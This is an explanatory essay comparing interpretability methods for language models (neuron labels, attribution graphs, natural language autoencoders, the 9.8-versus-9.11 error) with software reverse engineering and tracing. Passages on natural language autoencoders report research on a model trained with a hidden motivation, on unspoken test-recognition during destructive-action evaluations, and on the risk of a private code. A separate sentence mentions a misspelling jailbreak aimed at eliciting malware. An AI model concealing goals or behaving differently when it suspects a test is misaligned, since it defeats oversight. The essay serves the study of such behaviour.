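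Olah argues that understanding a program's instructions depends on understanding its variables. The instruction y = x + 5 is meaningless without knowing what x and y are. Similarly, a weight determines how one activation affects another, so interpreting the weight requires interpreting both activations. Companies often strip a program's binary before releasing it, which removes the variable names. Suppose a shop's code contained the line "total = price + shipping". In the stripped binary, an instruction adds the numbers at two memory locations and stores the result at a third. A reverse engineer who sees the result printed on receipts and sent to the card service can work out that it is a total.

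A reverse engineer must also decide which stretches of memory form a single variable. This is usually easy because processors work on whole bytes, and a byte mostly holds one thing. Olah suggests that something similar can happen in networks. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, which favors aligning concepts with individual neurons during training. This alignment fails in polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one concept. Compiled programs have a mild version of the same problem. A compiler often uses one register, a tiny store inside the processor, for a price in one part of the program and a loop counter in the next. A reverse engineer separates the two uses by their place in the code, and researchers might likewise separate a neuron's uses by context.

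The comparison fails at one important point. A stripped binary once had source code, in which a programmer gave each variable a meaning. When a reverse engineer labels a memory location "total", that label is right or wrong whether or not it proves useful, and anyone who finds the source can check it. Training produced the network's weights directly, so there is no source code or intended meaning to check a label against.

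This difference affects everyday work less than one might expect, because reverse engineers rarely see the source code. They test their guesses by predicting what the program will do next, just as researchers test labels for neurons. The source code matters more as a guarantee that a readable description exists, since a person wrote the program in pieces that a person could follow. Reverse engineers may recover that description with patience. Researchers have no such guarantee for a neural network, and some of its behaviour may have no description much shorter than the weights.

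Olah saw a related difficulty in defining a feature. Defining it as a meaningful property of the input excludes anything people don't understand, but allowing any function of the input lets in arbitrary mixtures such as "car or cat". Olah preferred to define features as the independent units into which a network's activations divide, while admitting that this definition is fuzzy. It also assumes that such units exist, whereas a programmer's variables exist by construction.

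### Whether an undesigned part can have a function

Labeling a neuron "detects months" usually implies something about what the neuron is for. Philosophers of biology have long argued over whether it makes sense to say what a thing is for when nobody designed it, as with the heart.

Larry Wright's *Functions* (1973) explained function by history. The function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X being there. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump, so pumping is the function and thumping is a side effect. The same rule applies to the card service, which exists because somebody wanted cards charged. Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) tied function more closely to copying, defining a heart's function as whatever earlier hearts did that explains why organisms kept producing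 more of them. A diseased heart that can't pump still has pumping as its function, which is why people can call it defective.

*Functional Analysis* (Robert Cummins, 1975) defines a part's function without reference to its history, as what the part contributes to some ability of the larger system that somebody wants to explain. If the ability is circulating blood, the heart's function is to pump. Its thumping is also a function if a doctor wants to explain how a chest produces sounds that help with diagnosis.

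Wright's account fits trained networks better than Millikan's does. Training nudges each weight in a direction that improves predictions, so many weights have their present values because of what those values did, and a part that formed this way is there because of its effects. But a neuron doesn't descend from earlier neurons that outcompeted their rivals, as Millikan's version requires, and the algorithm adjusts a single network instead of choosing among copies.

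By saving copies of a network during training, researchers can also study the relevant history, which biologists mostly can't do. Cammarata describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated jobs, but the training record shows that one developed from the other.

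But the historical account has a serious gap, because the training algorithm adjusts all the weights together to reduce the whole network's error, without singling out neurons, features or any other unit. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) starts from the idea that circuits, groups of parts that work together, compete and survive under training much as organisms do. It ends up treating the definition of a circuit as the real problem, since predictions about which circuits survive depend on what counts as a circuit. Selection can explain why a part is there only after someone has defined the part's boundaries, which in software the programmer does before the program first runs.

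A neuron's usefulness during training is also limited evidence of its purpose. Training rewards better predictions of text. A neuron that is active in medical warnings is there because it helped predict them, which does not make it a safety mechanism.

Cummins's account avoids these troubles and matches what interpretability researchers do. They pick an ability, such as completing facts about people, remove or change a part, and see what happens to the ability. They don't need to know how the part arose. But a part's function then depends on which ability they picked, so one neuron can have as many functions as there are abilities it contributes to. The account also makes it hard to call a part faulty, which matters when deciding what counts as a bug in a model.

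In software, engineers can compare the two kinds of function because they know what the card service was written to do and can measure what it does, and a mismatch is informative. For a neuron, they can measure what it does and sometimes reconstruct part of why it developed in training, but there is no programmer's intention to consult. Most neuron labels are therefore best read as claims about causal role, which need to be tested by ablation or similar experiments because correlation with a set of texts can't establish them.

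One reply is that if training produces the same part from many different random starts, the part is unlikely to be an accident of one run. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues reported in *Zoom In* (2020) that several image networks with different architectures contain neurons that detect curves. The evidence from language models is weaker. Gurnee and colleagues compared five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting point, and reported in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) that 1% to 5% of neurons had counterparts that consistently fired on the same inputs. Features might recur more often than neurons do. Recurrence suggests that something in the task or the data leads training to produce the part, as light led eyes to evolve more than once, but people still have to work out what that something is.

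Another reply is that software's advantage is smaller than it looks, because names go out of date and programmers leave. Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that a program's text doesn't contain everything its programmers know about it, and that the program dies when the team with that knowledge breaks up. Engineers who inherit such a program often do what interpretability researchers do, changing one thing at a time to see what breaks. This is a fair point about old code, and it makes designed semantics a matter of degree. But somebody once had to understand the components of even abandoned code to write them, and a misleading name gives the new engineers a specific claim to disprove.

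### The dispute over neurons in late 2026

How much we can trust names therefore depends on whether networks divide into parts that people can describe, which is an empirical question. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped establish the view that networks don't divide neatly into neurons, announced in an essay for Goodfire that he had changed his mind.

Cammarata begins with the original evidence for superposition, a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination back out, so it wasn't storage, and that nobody has published a second example. The neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape that both have, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting.

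The last layer of InceptionV1 had almost no neurons that anyone could interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements meant to help deep layers learn, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for all cars instead of several for particular kinds, whereas superposition implies that a network short of neurons will combine unrelated concepts in the same neuron.

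For language models the evidence is rougher. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so positive and negative activations count separately. This makes the result look slightly better, because a neuron with one job when positive and another when negative counts as two poles with one job each. Cammarata notes that the figures also depend on how weak an activation has to be before the auditors ignore it and on what they accept as a single job, and advises against taking any one score too seriously.

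Some neurons seemed to have a second purpose only because the labelling tools were poor. One neuron responds to the Titanic and also seemed to respond to various unrelated texts, but in many of those texts the next word was "boat". The labelling tool did not detect this because it used only the words before each activation.

Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, reached a similar conclusion in November by looking at neurons' outputs. For each context, they interpreted the vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers, and in most layers the outputs kept roughly the same meaning. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the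 fact.

The "John" neuron seems polysemantic if judged by its inputs, since password cracking and the Gospels are unrelated, but its output serves a single purpose. Programmers also judge shared code by its output. A function that formats dates has one meaning even if the billing system and the holiday calendar both call it, because its name describes what it returns. Some of the old evidence for polysemantic neurons may have come from labeling neurons by what activates them, which is like naming a function after its callers.

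The 1% figure counts unrelated concepts contributed at the same moment, so it can miss a neuron that does different jobs on different occasions. Tigges and colleagues, whose paper accompanies Cammarata's essay, sort a neuron's activations into modes according to which other neurons drive it and which use its output. They find that most neurons have a single mode, or one that is far more causally important than the rest. They also concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare extra mode for tornadoes. An engineer looking for an unforeseen failure would need to know about such rare modes.

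Superposition could also occur in one part of a transformer but not another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not among the feed-forward neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. The dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B make this plausible, since about 459,000 neurons write to a residual stream of only 4,096 numbers per token. If Linsefors is right, the vectors that pass between layers might not be readable even if the neurons are.

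Critics mostly accepted that the neurons were cleaner than people had thought, but questioned how much followed from this. Chris Potts of Stanford University, who co-authored the 2023 study that found the OpenAI labels inadequate, told MIT Technology Review that the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, according to *Media Monitor*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a large update. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) also reports his complaint that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

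Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right. Someone could know an accurate name for every function in a large program and still not know how the program works, because the names leave out how the functions combine. Cammarata agrees that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

The number of neurons involved is a further problem. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in prediction error within 2.9%, the figure in Goodfire's paper. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rises from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. By comparison, the biggest Dapper traces had thousands of spans for an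 entire request. inneratom-ai also found that the model Goodfire tested needs about 12% of its active neurons when the count includes the expert that runs on every token. Goodfire left that expert untouched and reported 7.8%. This correction is modest and matters less than the growth with model size. Cammarata's 90% figure has yet to be tested.

However, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. If both require about the same number of parts, neurons have an advantage, because researchers can study them in the original model without training a second one to approximate it.

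Labels also depend on the texts from which researchers derive them. Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work in which the explanation of a neuron changed when the dataset did. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but recalls that researchers took up interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations that nobody had seen. Testing a label on ordinary text justifies trusting it only on ordinary text. Observability in the strict sense concerns unforeseen states, in which a neuron may do something that its label doesn't cover, whereas the code that writes "cache miss" applies the same test in unusual conditions as in normal ones.

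The strongest practical evidence for the new view is that people can choose neurons by their labels and outputs and get some use from them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons this way to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, so their names carry real information. When labelled examples are available, though, training a classifier on them usually works better.

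### Translating activations into text

Researchers can also describe a whole activation vector at once instead of naming its parts. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) presents a method that uses three copies of one language model. The target model stays unchanged and supplies the activations. The verbaliser takes one activation vector and writes a text about it, and the reconstructor predicts the original vector from that text alone. Training rewards the verbaliser and the reconstructor together when the reconstructed vector is close to the original, so the text has to contain the information the reconstructor needs.

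In one demonstration, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet. The text produced from its activations mentioned "rabbit", the last word of the line, before the model wrote it.

A good reconstruction proves that the text carries information about the activations, but not that the information lies in the ordinary meaning of the words. Two models trained together could in principle develop a private code in which a phrase about the weather stood for something else. Anthropic reports that the texts became more informative as reconstruction improved, which is encouraging but needs a separate check.

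The best check was a game with a known answer. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation, which led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An auditor had to identify the motivation without seeing the training data that had caused it. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even with other interpretability tools. The game could be scored only because Anthropic had planted the motivation, which gave the investigators the equivalent of source code.

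Most uses of the method have no such answer to compare with. When Anthropic tested whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the texts suggested in 16% of cases that the model recognised a test, although it never wrote so in its answers. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, and below 1% in real conversations. One would expect this difference between tests and real use if the texts were tracking something real, but it can't confirm that any particular text is correct.

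Some of the texts are plainly wrong. One included a false statement that the context contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Anyone can catch this kind of error by checking the input, but a false statement about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens for every activation vector. Running it on every token of a long transcript is therefore impractical. Anthropic's researchers look for themes that recur across many of the texts and try to confirm them by other methods before relying on them.

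## Following one answer through the network

A label describes what one neuron or feature does in general. To explain a particular answer, an engineer also needs to know which parts contributed to it and how they affected one another. A distributed trace shows this for a website request. In March 2025 Anthropic published a counterpart for language models, the attribution graph, which links the features active on one prompt to the model's next token.

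### A tree of recorded calls

Sigelman and colleagues arrange the spans of a trace in a tree by giving each one an identifier and recording the identifier of its parent, the span that called it. Only the first span, the root, has no parent. The shopper's nine-second request might leave these records:

| Span | Parent | Name | Start (s) | End (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | pay | 0.0 | 9.0 |
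| 2 | 1 | check account | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1 | check stock | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1 | charge card | 0.2 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 4 | query database | 0.3 | 8.8 |

A program rebuilds the tree by matching each parent number with a span number. Span 5 has parent 4 because the query carried the identifier of the span that made it. The edge between them records a call that took place, and drawing it requires no theory of how the shop works.

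Google's engineers could have inferred the edges instead, but the company's shared libraries made that unnecessary. Sigelman and colleagues contrast Dapper with "black-box" schemes, which look only at when messages were sent and received, and use statistics to guess which ones belong to the same request. These schemes work on unmodified programs but need more data to be accurate.

Traces still contain mistakes, because Dapper sometimes connects an event to an unrelated request when a program hands work around in an unusual way. An edge also doesn't show that a call mattered to how long the request took. To find the calls that did, engineers use the times to pick out the critical path, the chain of spans that determines the request's total time. Here it runs from "pay" through "charge card" to the database, and doesn't include the stock check, which has an edge too. A Google engineer wrote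 a small library that extracts critical paths from search traces, and found that most of the slow searches had network trouble on their critical paths.

### Building a model that can be traced

Nothing in a transformer corresponds to the parent number in a software trace. Every layer adds its output to the same residual stream, and later layers receive only the sum. Even with the weights, researchers can't simply divide the result into separate contributions from each part, because the effect of one input on a neuron or an attention head depends on the other inputs.

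*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) gets around this by tracing a substitute for the model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time. One of the prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Haiku might first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence.

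The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of reconstructing activations it predicts a feed-forward layer's output from its input, so it can take the layer's place. In the cross-layer version, each feature takes its input from one layer and contributes to the predicted outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

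Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) lists the strengths of that layer's features, and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted feed-forward output. The matrices E and D are learned in training, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which 235 are active on an average token. A replacement model is a model that runs on these predictions instead of its own feed-forward layers.

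The second step adapts the replacement to a single prompt. The researchers freeze the attention weights, and the divisors the model uses to normalise its vectors, at their values from the original run. They also add back the transcoder's error at each layer and token, and each of these corrections becomes an error node in the graph. The adapted model then gives exactly the same output as the original. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this match is no evidence that the explanation is right, because the error nodes supply everything the transcoder misses.

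With so much held fixed, the effect of one feature on a later one is linear. The edge from a source s to a target t is:

edge(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

The weight w(s→t) adds up all the fixed routes from s to t, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, which promotes the word "Austin". The edge between them is 4 × 0.5 = 2. If a "capital" feature adds 1.2, an error node adds 0.8 and another feature subtracts 0.5, the total input to "say Austin" is 3.5. If this is above the threshold, the feature's activation is also 3.5, exactly the sum of its incoming edges.

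A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program prunes the graph. It ignores the edges' signs and divides the size of each edge by the total size of all edges entering the same node, so the shares for each node add up to 1. In the example, the edges entering "say Austin" have a total size of 4.5, so "Texas" has a share of 2/4.5, or 44%. If "say Austin" supplies half the input to the final output, the influence of "Texas" along that path is 22%. If a matrix M holds all the shares, the total influence over paths of every length is M + M² + M³ + …, which equals (I − M)⁻¹ − I. The program keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically removes nine nodes in ten.

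Hundreds of nodes can remain. The researchers label them by hand and merge those with similar roles into "supernodes". One of the Texas features, for instance, responds to law and government in Texas, but on this prompt only the connection to Texas matters. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered every case they needed.

### From Dallas to Austin

In the finished graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate features that promote the names of capitals. Both groups then feed into "say Austin". Other edges run directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku reasons in two steps on this prompt and uses a shortcut at the same time.

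The graph describes the substitute, so the researchers tested it on Haiku itself. They fixed their feature labels and groups before the tests. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for capitals hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

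The experiments hold attention fixed and also fix the feed-forward outputs up to a chosen layer, so the direct effect of one feature on the next is almost bound to agree with the graph. The real test is whether later effects, especially the change in the answer, match the prediction. "Sacramento" is strong evidence because a crude disturbance would be unlikely to produce the capital of the right state. However, the researchers often had to push features to negative values to change an answer, when setting them to zero should have been enough. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

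### How much the substitute captures

Without the error nodes and frozen attention, the replacement model often goes wrong. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on a small research model with 18 layers, using only prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to exclude easy tokens. Their best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of these prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for the replacement of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but on prompts from its own memory tasks. The difference may be due more to the prompts than to the transcoders. Neither figure is for Haiku, whose transcoder had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model.

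Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a researcher cannot trace a path back past one. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts from the prompt's tokens rather than from error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues report a score of 0.61 for one graph of a sentence about telephoning patent examiners, so 39% of the influence came from error nodes. Separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.37 on the same sentence. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports scores of about 0.8 on two small models.

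Unusual prompts can be much harder to trace. In one attempt to get Haiku to write malware by scrambling the spelling of words, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace the model's refusal to its source. A Dapper trace also breaks off when it reaches a program that doesn't use the instrumented libraries, but an engineer can add tracing to that program. Anthropic can train a larger dictionary to reduce the errors, though the gains diminish as the dictionary grows.

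Ameisen and colleagues also ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph had assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph had ranked all the effects correctly. In another test, they made the same change in the substitute model and the original. The effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The long chains of steps that make a graph resemble a trace are therefore its least reliable part.

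Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and the researchers judged for themselves what counted as insight.

### How a graph differs from a trace

An edge in Dapper records an event in the system that engineers want to understand, whereas an edge in an attribution graph is an exact calculation about a substitute model and only a hypothesis about the original. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia :: Copenhagen:", which calls for "Denmark", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contains a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapses this chain into features in the first layer. That makes the graph easier to follow but hides an interaction in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other. If the original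 model contains that interaction, the graph is wrong in the same way as a trace that shows "pay" querying the database directly and omits the card service between them.

The nodes depend on the dictionary, whereas programmers define the spans in a software trace, so two engineers who trace the same request see the same spans. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. This is an example of feature splitting, which also occurs in sparse autoencoders.

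In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured how much a transcoder's dictionary of features depends on its random starting values. They trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B, varying only those values within each pair. In dictionaries of a million features, about 22,000 had a close match in the other dictionary, and these made up 13.7% of feature activations. Nearly half of the matched features were copies of individual neurons.

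Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how the original layer and a transcoder respond to small changes in their input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the transcoder scored about 0.3. The features that copied neurons scored about 0.3 on their own, while all the others together scored only about 0.05. Most of the transcoder's features therefore seem to help reproduce the layer's output without reproducing how the layer computes it. This is a serious problem for a tool meant to show mechanisms, and the researchers who found it have ties to Anthropic. But their main results concern single-layer transcoders. They examined only two cross-layer transcoders, both for small models, and say their evidence that the cross-layer links are unfaithful is preliminary.

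A third difference is that a network has no list of the parts it called. The card service either runs during a request or doesn't, so the spans show which services took part. In most transformers, every neuron and attention head runs on every token, even if it contributes almost nothing, so researchers have to choose how small a contribution to ignore. Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception because an engineer can log exactly which experts the router chose, although nobody has assigned those experts a purpose.

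Attribution graphs also normally leave out inactive features, which can matter as much as active ones. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default, and features for familiar people and facts suppress them. To explain why the model made something up, a researcher may need to know why the "can't answer" features were off. A trace doesn't show calls that never happened either, but an engineer can notice that a fraud check is missing because the code specifies when it should run.

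Unlike the trace, the graph estimates how much one part promoted or suppressed another, because each edge has a size and a sign. The shop's trace shows that "pay" checked the stock, but not whether the reply had any effect.

### Explaining where attention goes

Freezing attention left a large gap in the first graphs. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph showed that the answer came from the earlier "Sally" token, but not why the model attended to that token. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the "B" in the list of options, but didn't show how the model determined that B was correct.

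*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) filled much of this gap. An attention head scores a pair of tokens by multiplying the vectors at their two positions together, with a fixed matrix in between. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. With two features at one position and three at the other, there are six products, and the largest ones show which pairs of features contributed most to the head's attention. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge.

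For "Aunt Sally", the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from what those heads could match at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and predicted common names for aunts. On the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B.

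The improvement has drawbacks. Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, so effects that pass through feed-forward layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied. They also had to alter 3% to 10% of the model's heads to change the answer about Sally, probably because other heads take over when some stop attending. And the method doesn't automatically show why a head didn't attend to other tokens, which can matter as much as why it attended to this one.

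### Open tools and replications

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced *circuit-tracer*, a free library built by participants in its fellowship programme with Decode Research. The library computes graphs for models with published weights, displays them in a browser and lets users change features to test them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that computing a graph takes seconds for a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion, when the graph is limited to the 7,500 most influential features. Training the transcoder takes much longer. *CLT-Forge* needed 17 hours on a machine with eight high-end GPUs for a model with about a billion parameters.

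Interpreting a graph is still slow. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the method to a model that processes images, but relied on human experts to derive the final circuit. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a pipeline in which language models label and group the features, but the pipeline does not account for the features' locations or connections. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) compares graphs from before and after an edit to one fact, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, much as engineers compare traces from before and after a software release. The tool's public version supports only one small model, Gemma-2-2B.

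Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on a task that researchers already partly understood. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small should continue with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien found in 2023 that certain neurons suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder to look for the same mechanism. The transcoder had 589,824 features and matched the model on 59% of tokens.

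The graph did lead to features that promote larger numbers, without the laborious experiments of the original study, but the results were less tidy. One of the most influential features favoured years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, and another contributed only when that year was 11. A third promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. A fourth promoted even numbers after odd ones, and in ordinary text it was active just before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons". Goodfire chose the features from one prompt and picked the published examples by hand, and suggests that averaging over many prompts might give a cleaner circuit. The replication supports using the graphs to find features worth investigating, but not treating them as a record of what the model did.

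Arora and colleagues checked the Dallas result by tracing Llama-3.1-8B's computation through the model's own neurons instead of training a dictionary. They held the nonlinear steps fixed only while estimating each neuron's effect, and ran their tests on the original model. They first tried the method on subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". To test a circuit, they set every neuron outside it to its average value and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. Leaving about 200 neurons unchanged preserved nearly all of that preference, although a different set might pass the same test.

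Researchers found small groups of neurons that link a city to its state on questions about cities, states and capitals, and could change the model's answer by steering those neurons. They studied another company's model and did not use a transcoder, so the intermediate step through the state is unlikely to be an artefact of Anthropic's dictionary.

However, graphs built from neurons still leave some influence unexplained if they are small enough to read. A graph that includes every neuron has no reconstruction errors, but it is far too large to read. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the 10 to 100 strongest neurons per token in each layer, the graphs had lower replacement scores than graphs from one widely used family of transcoders, but not lower than graphs from another.

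## One arithmetic error explained in three ways

The Dallas graph explains a right answer, but engineers usually open a debugger because something has gone wrong. Interpretability researchers have studied one wrong answer in unusual detail. When asked which is bigger, 9.8 or 9.11, Llama-3.1-8B often answers 9.11. Transluce traced the error to neurons with labels such as "Bible verses". Another researcher traced it to attention heads in a single layer, and a third line of work suggests that it comes from how models store numbers.

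### A debugging session in Monitor

Kevin Meng, Vincent Huang and colleagues describe Transluce's tool in *Monitor: An AI-Driven Observability Interface* (2024). The user starts by typing the question into an ordinary chat, gets the wrong answer and asks which neurons were involved.

Monitor can rank neurons by activation, which brings up those that respond most strongly to the text. Many of them have no bearing on the answer, so it can also rank neurons by attribution:

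attribution = a × ∂(log p)/∂a

Here a is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the token that the model produced. The derivative is how fast log p changes with the activation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 and a derivative of 0.3. Its attribution is 0.6, so switching it off should lower log p by about 0.6, which would cut a probability of 60% to about 33%. A neuron with an activation of 5 and a derivative of 0.01 would rank first by activation, but its attribution is only 0.05. The estimate assumes that log p changes linearly as the activation falls to zero. This is often untrue for large changes, so users have to check the estimate by switching neurons off.

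Monitor shows these neurons with labels from Choi and colleagues, who report that the labels score about as well as a human expert's on automated metrics. A component Transluce calls an AI linter then groups neurons with related labels and flags groups that seem out of place. For this question, the main groups it flagged were neurons related to the September 11 attacks and neurons related to Bible verses.

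To test a suspected cause, the user types a phrase such as "Bible verses". Monitor finds 500 neurons whose labels match the phrase, about one in every 900 in the model, and switches them off. The user then asks the question again. This is much like changing a variable in a debugger and letting the program continue, except that some of the 500 neurons may have the wrong label.

Users could apply the same routine to other mistakes. A reader commenting on *Introducing Transluce: A Letter from the Founders* asked Llama how many rs there are in "berry", and it answered zero. Monitor showed clusters of neurons about currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the reader suppressed those neurons, Llama correctly answered two. This is one success on one question, and the reader doesn't mention suppressing unrelated neurons for comparison.

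### What switching off the Bible neurons proved

Transluce did make that comparison for the decimals, on 1,280 questions. Llama got 55% of them right with nothing switched off, hardly better than guessing. It scored between 54% and 57% with random sets of neurons off, and 76% with the Bible-verse neurons off. The best combination of concepts reached 79% according to Transluce's table, or 77% according to its text.

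The discrepancy in the last figure hardly matters because the main effect is so large. On 1,280 questions, chance would typically move a score by about 1.4 percentage points, but this score rose by 21 points. About 270 more answers were right, so the number of errors fell by nearly half. The labels were therefore useful for finding neurons that affect the error.

Llama may have been reading the numbers as Bible verses, where 9:11 comes after 9:8, but Transluce treated this as one possibility among others. Dates and software versions follow the same order, with 9/11 coming after 9/8 and version 9.11 after version 9.8. In all three systems, the second number is a whole number that counts upwards. The neurons might respond to any pair of numbers written like this, and have a Bible label only because Bible references activate them most. Or they might interfere with the comparison for some reason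 unrelated to what activates them.

Switching off 500 random neurons can't rule these possibilities out, because most neurons contribute little on any one token and losing them may barely disturb the model. A stricter control would switch off 500 neurons that are just as active on these numbers but have unrelated labels. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, show why the size of the disturbance matters. They suppressed three features of a small model together and, separately, pushed the model equally hard in random directions. Suppressing the features reduced 7 of 72 answers to strings of placeholders, compared with 6 of 2,400 for the random directions. Because the disturbances were equally large, the difference must come from their direction.

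The same study adds to the evidence that a label based on the texts that activate a feature can be a poor guide to what the feature causes. One feature activated on passages in which the model denies being human, and it was labelled accordingly. Moderately increasing its activation made the model drop the denial and, in some samples, talk like a contemplative philosopher. The study used sparse-autoencoder features in other models, so it suggests but does not show that the labels on Monitor's neurons can mislead in the same way.

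The simple version of the story has persisted despite these doubts. In the December 2024 talk *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, Steinhardt listed the decimal error among the puzzles that Transluce had used Monitor "to understand". People were still repeating the Bible explanation in April 2026.

### A linter without written rules

The word "linter" comes from a program that Johnson (1978), in *Lint, a C Program Checker*, wrote for the programming language C. Lint reads source code without running it and reports likely bugs. It enforces C's type rules more strictly than the compilers of the time did. It can also flag code that won't work on other machines, and code that is legal but wasteful or error-prone. A modern linter would flag this line, for instance:

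if (total = 100)

In C, a single equals sign stores a value, so the line sets the total to 100 instead of checking whether it is 100. The compiler accepts the line, but the linter can flag it because people have documented what the symbol means and know which mistake programmers tend to make with it. Anyone who gets the warning can look up the rule and decide whether it applies.

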